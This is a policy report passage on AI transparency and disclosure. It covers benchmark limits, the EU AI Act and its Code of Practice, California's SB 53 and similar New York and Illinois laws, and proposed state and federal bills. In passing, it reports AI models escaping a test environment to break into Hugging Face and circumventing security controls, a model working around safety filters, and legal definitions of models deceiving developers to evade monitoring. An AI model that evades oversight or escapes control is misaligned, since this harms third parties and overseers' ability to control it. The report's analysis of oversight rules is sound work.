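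**Incidents.** A benchmark measures replies to invented prompts. It can't show how many people have misused a model or what harm followed.

Outsiders can't test a model that a company is still using only internally unless the company gives them access, as some companies do for government institutes.

In each AILuminate test, testers send one prompt and judge one reply. This can't reveal behavior that unfolds over many steps, such as Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters, or harm that builds up over a long conversation. MLCommons said it would announce a timeline for testing agents in 2025, but its later overview of AILuminate lists no agent test.

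Even for released models, testers may need the company's consent. With its French results, MLCommons lists three models, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that qualified for testing but were left out because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Publishing this list is good practice, since readers otherwise wouldn't know these models were missing.

### Leaked questions, easy tests and automated judges

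HELM's prompts are public, so others can check its results, but developers could also train their models on them. MLCommons tries to allow checking and prevent such training by publishing 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeping another 12,000 hidden for the official test. It also forbids suppliers from selling the prompts to anyone else, and it can permanently ban a system from the benchmark if the developer tunes the system to the test.

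These precautions are sensible but incomplete. Ghosh and colleagues disclose that MLCommons didn't search the web for copies of its prompts. The hidden prompts also pass through the developer's servers whenever MLCommons tests an online service, and MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data. Secrecy also doesn't stop models from recognizing a test, because a model can recognize a prompt as artificial without having seen it before.

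MLCommons handles saturation better than HELM does. Its reference system should become safer as small open models improve, so a developer would have to improve too to keep the same grade. No tested system has come close to the limit for "Excellent". But stricter grading doesn't make the prompts harder. They imitate users with little or moderate knowledge, so a good grade is weak evidence that a system would resist determined attackers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get many more unsafe replies. When the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts in one exploratory study, their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

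Benchmark suites use automated judges because having people read every reply would cost too much, but these judges make mistakes. MLCommons trained its judges on examples that three people had each labeled, and it uses several models so that no developer's own judge can favor its products. It set them to miss as few bad replies as possible, so they wrongly flag many good ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that these errors largely cancel out because the same judges also grade the reference system. This is true only if the judges make similar mistakes on every system, which outsiders can't check because MLCommons keeps the judges secret to stop developers from using them as a filter. The uncertainty for a single system can span more than one grade. For the jailbreak test, MLCommons says the error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

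### Who pays for the tests?

Companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose to have their systems included in the first results. Employees of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Intel and other AI companies helped develop the benchmark. Nvidia, which employs the AILuminate paper's first-named author, is one of the three companies missing from the French results.

MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organization's mission, that anyone can join the working group, and that several outside suppliers wrote the prompts. It also says there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. The open process is a real protection, and the published results don't look like favors to sponsors, since no system received the top grade. The argument about incentives is less convincing, because MLCommons offers the grades as a guide for purchasers, and a better grade could increase a company's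 sales.

Companies' control over which grades are published is a bigger concern than cheating. A company that expects a bad grade can ask MLCommons not to publish it, and the public then learns only that the grade is missing.

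## What must developers disclose under EU law?

The EU's AI Act is mandatory for developers of general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. By contrast, companies can refuse to take part in an index or ask a benchmark's makers to withhold their grade. Most of the information the Act requires goes to downstream developers or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The only document developers must make public is a summary of the content used to train the model.

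### Which models count

EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 computing operations and can generate language. The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

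Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission can designate other models based on criteria such as their number of users or access to tools.

The experts who drafted the rules for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. They warned in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

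### Eight duties and who sees the results

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces four more for developers of models with systemic risk. Developers can meet both sets by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary, much more detailed document the Commission published in July 2025.

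| Duty | Who sees the result under the Act | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | A standard form |
| Information for downstream developers | Downstream developers | The same form, and answers to further questions, normally within 14 days |
| Copyright policy | Nobody specified | A chapter on copyright |
| Summary of training content | Public | Nothing, since the AI Office provides a separate template |
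| Model evaluation (systemic risk only) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Full results to the AI Office around the time of release |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (systemic risk only) | Nobody specified | Two documents for the AI Office, with public summaries in some cases |
| Serious incidents (systemic risk only) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report |
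| Cybersecurity (systemic risk only) | Nobody specified | A description for the AI Office |

The copyright policy must explain how the developer will comply with EU copyright law. In particular, the developer must identify and respect any notice that opts a rights holder's work out of text and data mining. Article 53 doesn't require the developer to publish the policy, so an author may be unable to read it.

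The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page lists evaluation results and a description of this testing among the extra documentation for models with systemic risk.

Some open models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, which is sensible because downloadable weights reveal little about the data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

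### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form that covers the documentation for both authorities and downstream developers. The form overlaps considerably with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani also helped lead. Companies answer the index in public, but none of the form's fields is meant for the public. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the information.

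| Part of the form | What downstream developers receive | What only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Names of the developer and model, release dates, and any earlier model it was built from | Evidence that a copy of the model is authentic |
| Model properties | Architecture, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and a range for the number of parameters | Design choices and the exact number of parameters |
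| Distribution and licenses | Ways to get the model, type of license, and extras such as training code | Full list of distribution channels, and the license itself |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or restricted uses, suitable products, and the tools, hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
| Training process | Nothing | Main steps, techniques, and the reasons for key choices |
| Data | Types of data, broad categories of source, and methods of cleaning | How the developer obtained and selected the data, its amount and subject matter, and checks for illegal content and bias |
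| Computing | Nothing | Training time, number of operations, and how the developer measured them |
| Energy | Nothing | Energy for training, computation for running the model, and how the developer measured them |

The AI Office gets the most precise figures. For example, a developer states its training computation to two significant figures for the AI Office, but only to the nearest power of ten for national authorities. The recommended length of a description ranges from 20 words for the architecture to 400 for the training process.

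Downstream developers get less information than the law seems to require. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the "number of parameters" among the information they must receive, but the form gives them only a range. The top range, "more than 1 trillion", is less informative than the "1.5T-scale" in xAI's public model card for Grok 4.6. Article 53 protects trade secrets, so the range may be a lawful compromise.

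The form also has no field for test results, which is a bigger gap. A company choosing a model for medical advice would learn the model's intended uses, but not how often it gets medical questions wrong. The company can ask for more information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but it has to know what to ask for. A signatory normally has 14 days to reply.

The AI Office also gets the documentation only on request. Its request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and can cover only the fields it strictly needs. A developer has to keep the documentation for ten years after release, but much of it could go undisclosed for that whole time.

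### The summary of training content

The public summary covers training data, the subject on which companies disclose least in the Transparency Index.

Article 53 calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary" and leaves the format to a template from the AI Office. The template defines the categories of source that developers also use on the Model Documentation Form:

- publicly available datasets;
- private datasets from third parties;
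- material collected by crawling the web;
- data from users;
- synthetic data, which the developer generates or has others generate for it;
- data collected by other means.

The categories prevent an answer as vague as Google's reply to the index. But a novelist checking whether a company trained on her books, or a newspaper checking whether someone sold its archive, needs the names of datasets, websites and suppliers as well as the categories. The public may also not learn how the company obtained the rights to third-party data, because the form has a place to explain this to authorities if the summary doesn't cover it.

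### The safety framework

A signatory whose model has systemic risk must also write a company safety framework. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, require it to cover:

- when the developer will run quick extra tests during a model's development and use;
- its tiers of risk, why it chose them, and the mitigations it would need at each tier;
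- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to go ahead, and how;
- who is responsible for managing the risks;
- how it will update the framework.

The forecasts could be especially useful, because they warn the AI Office about a dangerous model before the model exists.

At least once a year after release, the developer must review whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework, and must record any lapses and the reasons for them. This addresses a weakness in SaferAI's ratings, which give companies credit even for promises they break. However, the rule on notifying the AI Office covers only the framework and its updates, not the review.

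The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing responsibility for risk among four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. One way to satisfy the Code is to assign risk monitoring to a senior executive who doesn't also run research or products. Of the policies that SaferAI rated, only Anthropic's included a similar role, so many companies may need to reorganize.

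### The model report

The second document, the model report, covers one model and resembles a detailed model card. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, it must contain:

- a description of the model, how the developer trained it, and how people use it;
- the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt;
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion;
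- all test results relevant to systemic risk, including how the developer ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's full ability and, where applicable, how people did;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safety and security mitigations, with the limitations of the safety measures;
- any available reports from external evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
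- plans for developing the model over the next six months.

These requirements would fill many of the gaps in public model cards. xAI has signed this part of the Code, so the AI Office may have the human baseline missing from the virology result in Grok 4.6's card. The developer must also state the conditions under which its safety argument would fail, which is close to what Mowshowitz wanted from Anthropic on biology. The random samples are a useful check on the developer's interpretation, since the developer can't pick only the most reassuring replies.

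The Code defines independent evaluators as people with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It also lets them keep control over publishing their findings.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model with systemic risk on Monday, 1 March 2027. It would face these deadlines:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027, or four weeks after notifying the Commission about the model if that is sooner | Confirm the safety framework internally |
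| Five business days after confirming it | Give the AI Office the framework without redactions |
| 1 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the model report |
| 22 March 2027 | Last date for a delayed model report |
| 1 September 2027 | Update the report, if the model is still among the developer's most capable |
| 1 March 2028 | Review the framework, if nothing has required an earlier review |

The developer can delay only if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. Even so, people could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results. The developer can also skip the six-month update in some cases, such as when the model's abilities haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

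Under these steps, a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The Office receives the developer's argument that the model is safe enough, and can act if it finds the argument unconvincing.

The developer has to publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. It can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the report if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that meets the Code's criteria for a safe reference model.

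### Reporting incidents

The time allowed for a first incident report depends on the harm. A developer has:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

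The deadline for the first report runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. Signatories must therefore look for incidents, including in news reports, police reports and social media posts. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code doesn't require them to publish any of these reports.

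### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Linagora, Open Hippo and Pleias. The list is shorter than it was in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories.

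xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It will have to show in some other way that it complies with the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, according to Kroet. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and AI21 Labs, which are also in the Transparency Index, aren't on the list either.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing reduces paperwork and uncertainty, but the Code itself says that following it isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Article 53 grants a presumption of compliance only for official European standards, although CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes signing the Code as creating the same presumption.

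The Code could require some signatories to disclose more than they have so far. If one of Mistral's models has systemic risk, the company has to give the AI Office the kind of safety framework it promised in Seoul but didn't publish, though the public might see only a summary.

### When the duties and powers began

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

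Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). These include Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which the 2025 Transparency Index scored.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models continue as planned. The amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain products built on general-purpose models.

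### Should the AI Office be the only reader?

The Code requires developers to document much of what model cards leave out, but most of this documentation goes only to the EU AI Office. So researchers can't check the tests, and downstream developers can't use the results to choose a safer model. Partnership on AI has raised the same concern about confidential reporting in general.

Security is a strong reason to keep some of the material confidential. Sample replies from a test on biological weapons might contain usable instructions, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model's weights could help someone steal them. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, since people harmed by a model could cite a public report in court.

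But security doesn't justify keeping the whole report private. Human scores on a test, the terms of an evaluator's contract and the conditions that would change a developer's conclusion are unlikely to help an attacker. The Code also lets companies remove information for commercial reasons, which have nothing to do with public safety. A better rule would have developers publish the report by default and redact the dangerous parts. Anthropic showed that this is practical when it published its August 2026 risk report with redactions.

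Relying on the AI Office as the only reader also requires it to have enough staff. In July 2025 the safety chapter's drafters called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. The European Commission has since added a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser, and confidential channels for whistleblowers and downstream developers, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels should help the AI Office find violations, but downstream developers can't report problems in documents they haven't seen.

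A confidential system also fails if the regulator doesn't receive the information. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the incident may depend on whether that duty applies to models that aren't on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. The blog post did inform researchers and customers at the same time as the regulator, which a confidential incident report wouldn't have done.

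## What must developers disclose under US state law?

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish some of the information that the EU's Code of Practice has them send only to a regulator, though in far less detail. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to post their safety frameworks online and publish a report with each new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no comparable law, but a bill introduced there is aimed at all three state laws.

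### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies to any developer that trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

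A fixed threshold for computing power limits OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1, that it was "not a frontier model", because the company can no longer decide that for itself. But outsiders can rarely check whether a model meets the threshold, since developers disclose least about computing power for the models that probably used the most. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law applies.

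The law addresses only "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
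- escape the control of its developer or user.

This definition doesn't cover bias, bad medical advice or most of the other harms that AILuminate tests for. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

### A framework the company must follow

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased weights. The framework must also cover models the developer uses internally, including the risk that one of them gets around human oversight.

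The duty to follow the framework is the main advance on voluntary policies, because California can penalize a developer that breaks it. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. A developer could set a threshold so high that no model will reach it and still comply. The penalty may also encourage developers to write vague commitments, such as "we may consider", because these are very hard to violate.

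One rule partly makes up for this by requiring a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that weakens a pledge to pause must now publicly explain why.

### What one release requires

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue releases a model on Monday, 1 March 2027, after training it with 3 × 10^26 operations. California would require the following:

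| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The safety framework | Public | Already online |
| The developer's website and a way to contact it; the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Public | By 1 March |
| Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework | Public | By 1 March |
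| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

The developer can put all the public information about the model in its model card. If the developer's revenue were below $500 million, it would have to publish only the basic facts in the second row, which would fit on a page.

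Delays like those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 would now miss the deadline and break the law if the model was above the threshold. However, giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as a release, so a company might try to avoid the deadline by describing a public preview that way.

SB 53 requires much less detail. A developer has to summarize its results, but it doesn't have to give the number of questions, the margin of error or the scores of human experts. The "extent" of outside involvement probably doesn't include evaluators' names or the terms of their contracts, so xAI's statement that unnamed evaluators "corroborated" its hacking results might well be enough. SB 53 also doesn't require disclosures about training data. A separate California law, summarized in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their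 training data.

Developers may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These justifications are useful, but "trade secrets" is a broad category, and companies already give similar reasons for much of what they withhold from the Transparency Index.

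### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

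If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

This list leaves a large gap. If a foreign government stole a model's weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone with them, the developer might not have to report the theft in California. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it would have to report it within five days.

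Under this definition, a company could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi told Newsweek that hundreds of agents "circumvented security controls and compromised third-party infrastructure" (*California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, only the fourth category could apply. That category applies only if the models deceived OpenAI itself, and it excludes evaluations designed to provoke such deception.

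SB 53 exempts individual reports from the state's public records law, so the public won't see them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without names, starting in 2027. It can also pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

According to GovBuddy's copy of the statute, developers may not retaliate against employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The statute protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate the problem, but it doesn't list journalists.

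A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The chapter protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

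A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- fails to report an incident;
- breaks its own framework;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance.

Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The clause doesn't cover developers below the revenue threshold, but they still have to publish basic facts and report incidents.

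For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine in California is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine for such a company is €15 million. The threat of bad publicity may therefore matter more in California than the fine.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended act closely follows SB 53. The New York State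 Senate's text repeats, almost word for word, California's statement that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The table shows the main differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties in January 2028 |
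| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Filings on ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No section on the subject | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

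If the developer in the example discovered an incident at noon on Wednesday, 10 March 2027, it would have to report it by 25 March in California and by noon on Saturday, 13 March, in the other two states. In Illinois, the report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

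New York's most important difference may be its regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make and enforce rules, so it could probably ask for more detail without a new law. However, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only the attorney general can enforce each of the three laws. Large developers must also pay towards the cost of administering New York's act, according to BillTrack50.

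The biggest addition is the Illinois audit. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has followed its framework. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

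The audits would give the public its first regular check on whether developers keep their promises. But a developer with a weak framework can follow it perfectly and pass the audit. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be rehired the next year.

Lawyers disagree about whether having three similar state laws is a burden. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard. The second description fits better so far, because a developer could write one framework for all three states and meet every incident-reporting deadline by following the shortest one.

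### The first year of SB 53

There seems to be no published review of how fully developers complied with SB 53 in 2026. The state won't start publishing summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until 2027, and these will contain only combined, anonymous information.

The little evidence available comes from the companies' documents and from lawmakers. xAI dated its framework 31 December 2025, just before the law took effect, which suggests that the deadline prompted it to publish, though it had issued earlier policies too. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, states that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the reporting threshold. It also states that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control came from companies'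 voluntary reports. Bauer-Kahan is promoting a stricter law, so she has a reason to stress the failures of this one, but the wording of the statute supports her on this point.

### Trust, but verify how?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the thinking behind SB 53. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is a way to gather evidence in the meantime. The companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify what the companies claim.

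The argument for trust is reasonable because testing methods change quickly. A legislature that wrote a particular benchmark into law in 2025 might now be stuck with one that every model passes.

SB 53 is weaker on verification than on disclosure. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no explicit power to test a model or demand the unredacted version of a document, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand documents and obtain access to models. California's attorney general can sue, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation. In practice, the state depends heavily on whistleblowers and on what companies choose to summarize.

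Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call SB 53 a first step and argue that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity, make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One writer now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and notes that all three did the work before changing jobs.

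Critics argue that California gave up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that the bill traded away safety and liability provisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the main state bills following the veto of SB 1047 similarly put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability. In its own analysis, the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch".

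The criticism of SB 53 over outside audits is strong, because the law requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't clearly require them to use any. Illinois went further nine months later.

None of the three state laws lets an injured person sue a developer for violating it, as MultiState points out. However, SB 53 explicitly preserves duties under other laws. A victim could still bring an ordinary lawsuit, and might use the developer's published framework as evidence of the precautions it had promised.

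Politics also limited how strict the law could be. Governor Newsom had already vetoed one tougher bill, and a second veto might have left California with no law.

### California's December 2026 bills

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced several bills that would move from disclosure towards direct control. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. The table draws on her office's summary, Newsweek and Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*.

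| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours, or one hour if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Risk assessment | As the developer's framework provides | Before internal use and before release |
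| Independent oversight | No required evaluator | Evaluators whom the state assigns to large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | Orders to suspend a model's training, use or release |

The lower computing threshold would match the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. AB 1 would also expand the definition of an incident to cover losses of control like those of summer 2026, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

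The most significant change in AB 1 is its use of evaluators. Illinois will let a developer hire its own auditor once a year, but under AB 1 the state would assign evaluators to work inside the company. They would be harder to pressure and could see problems that published summaries leave out. But California would need to find enough qualified people and keep them from becoming too close to the companies they watch. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

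State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would go further by requiring developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. An independent party would verify the figures. The reports would reveal information that companies guard closely. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research, delay the use of new models to automate AI research, and require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to risk mitigation. Newsweek quotes Becker describing the bill as a mechanism to pace AI development "when capabilities outpace safety".

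Mowshowitz endorses both bills, though he expects AB 1's authors to fix technical problems and predicts "very good objections" to SB 27's key provisions. He writes that a year earlier he would not have supported a bill like SB 27, for fear of poor or overly aggressive implementation. He now considers the risk worth taking, because AI that improves itself could be less than a year away. Several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, speaking for themselves, have also welcomed one or both bills, though one was unsure about capping research at a fraction of a company's computing power.

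Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the wider package includes a temporary ban on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns. These are all proposals, and lawmakers may change them considerably before any vote.

### Could Congress override the states?

In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The proposal was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

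The two sponsors never introduced that draft, but on 23 July 2026 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as referred to committee. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new".

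Obernolte's office argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of differing state laws. The argument is weak because the three state laws closely resemble one another, but it would be stronger if California passed AB 1 and other states didn't pass similar bills.

The FRONTIER Act would impose obligations as well as remove them. It would require developers to publish frameworks and model reports, as the states do, and add annual audits for large developers. The very largest would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether their precautions were adequate, which goes beyond the Illinois check on compliance. As summarized, the Act would count any theft of weights or loss of control as an incident, whereas SB 53 counts them only if somebody was hurt. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, and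 state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the law.

States would lose the freedom to go further, since the clause could block much of AB 1. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new one begins on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

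## What do voluntary government and international frameworks ask for?

Before these laws took effect, governments mostly had to rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Four of the schemes they set up still apply to foundation models. Only two, the G7's questionnaire and the commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul, lead to anything the public can read.

| Scheme | Request to the company | Who sees the result | If a company ignores it |
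|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process reporting framework | Answer a questionnaire on how it manages risk | Public | No penalty, but its name is missing from a public list |
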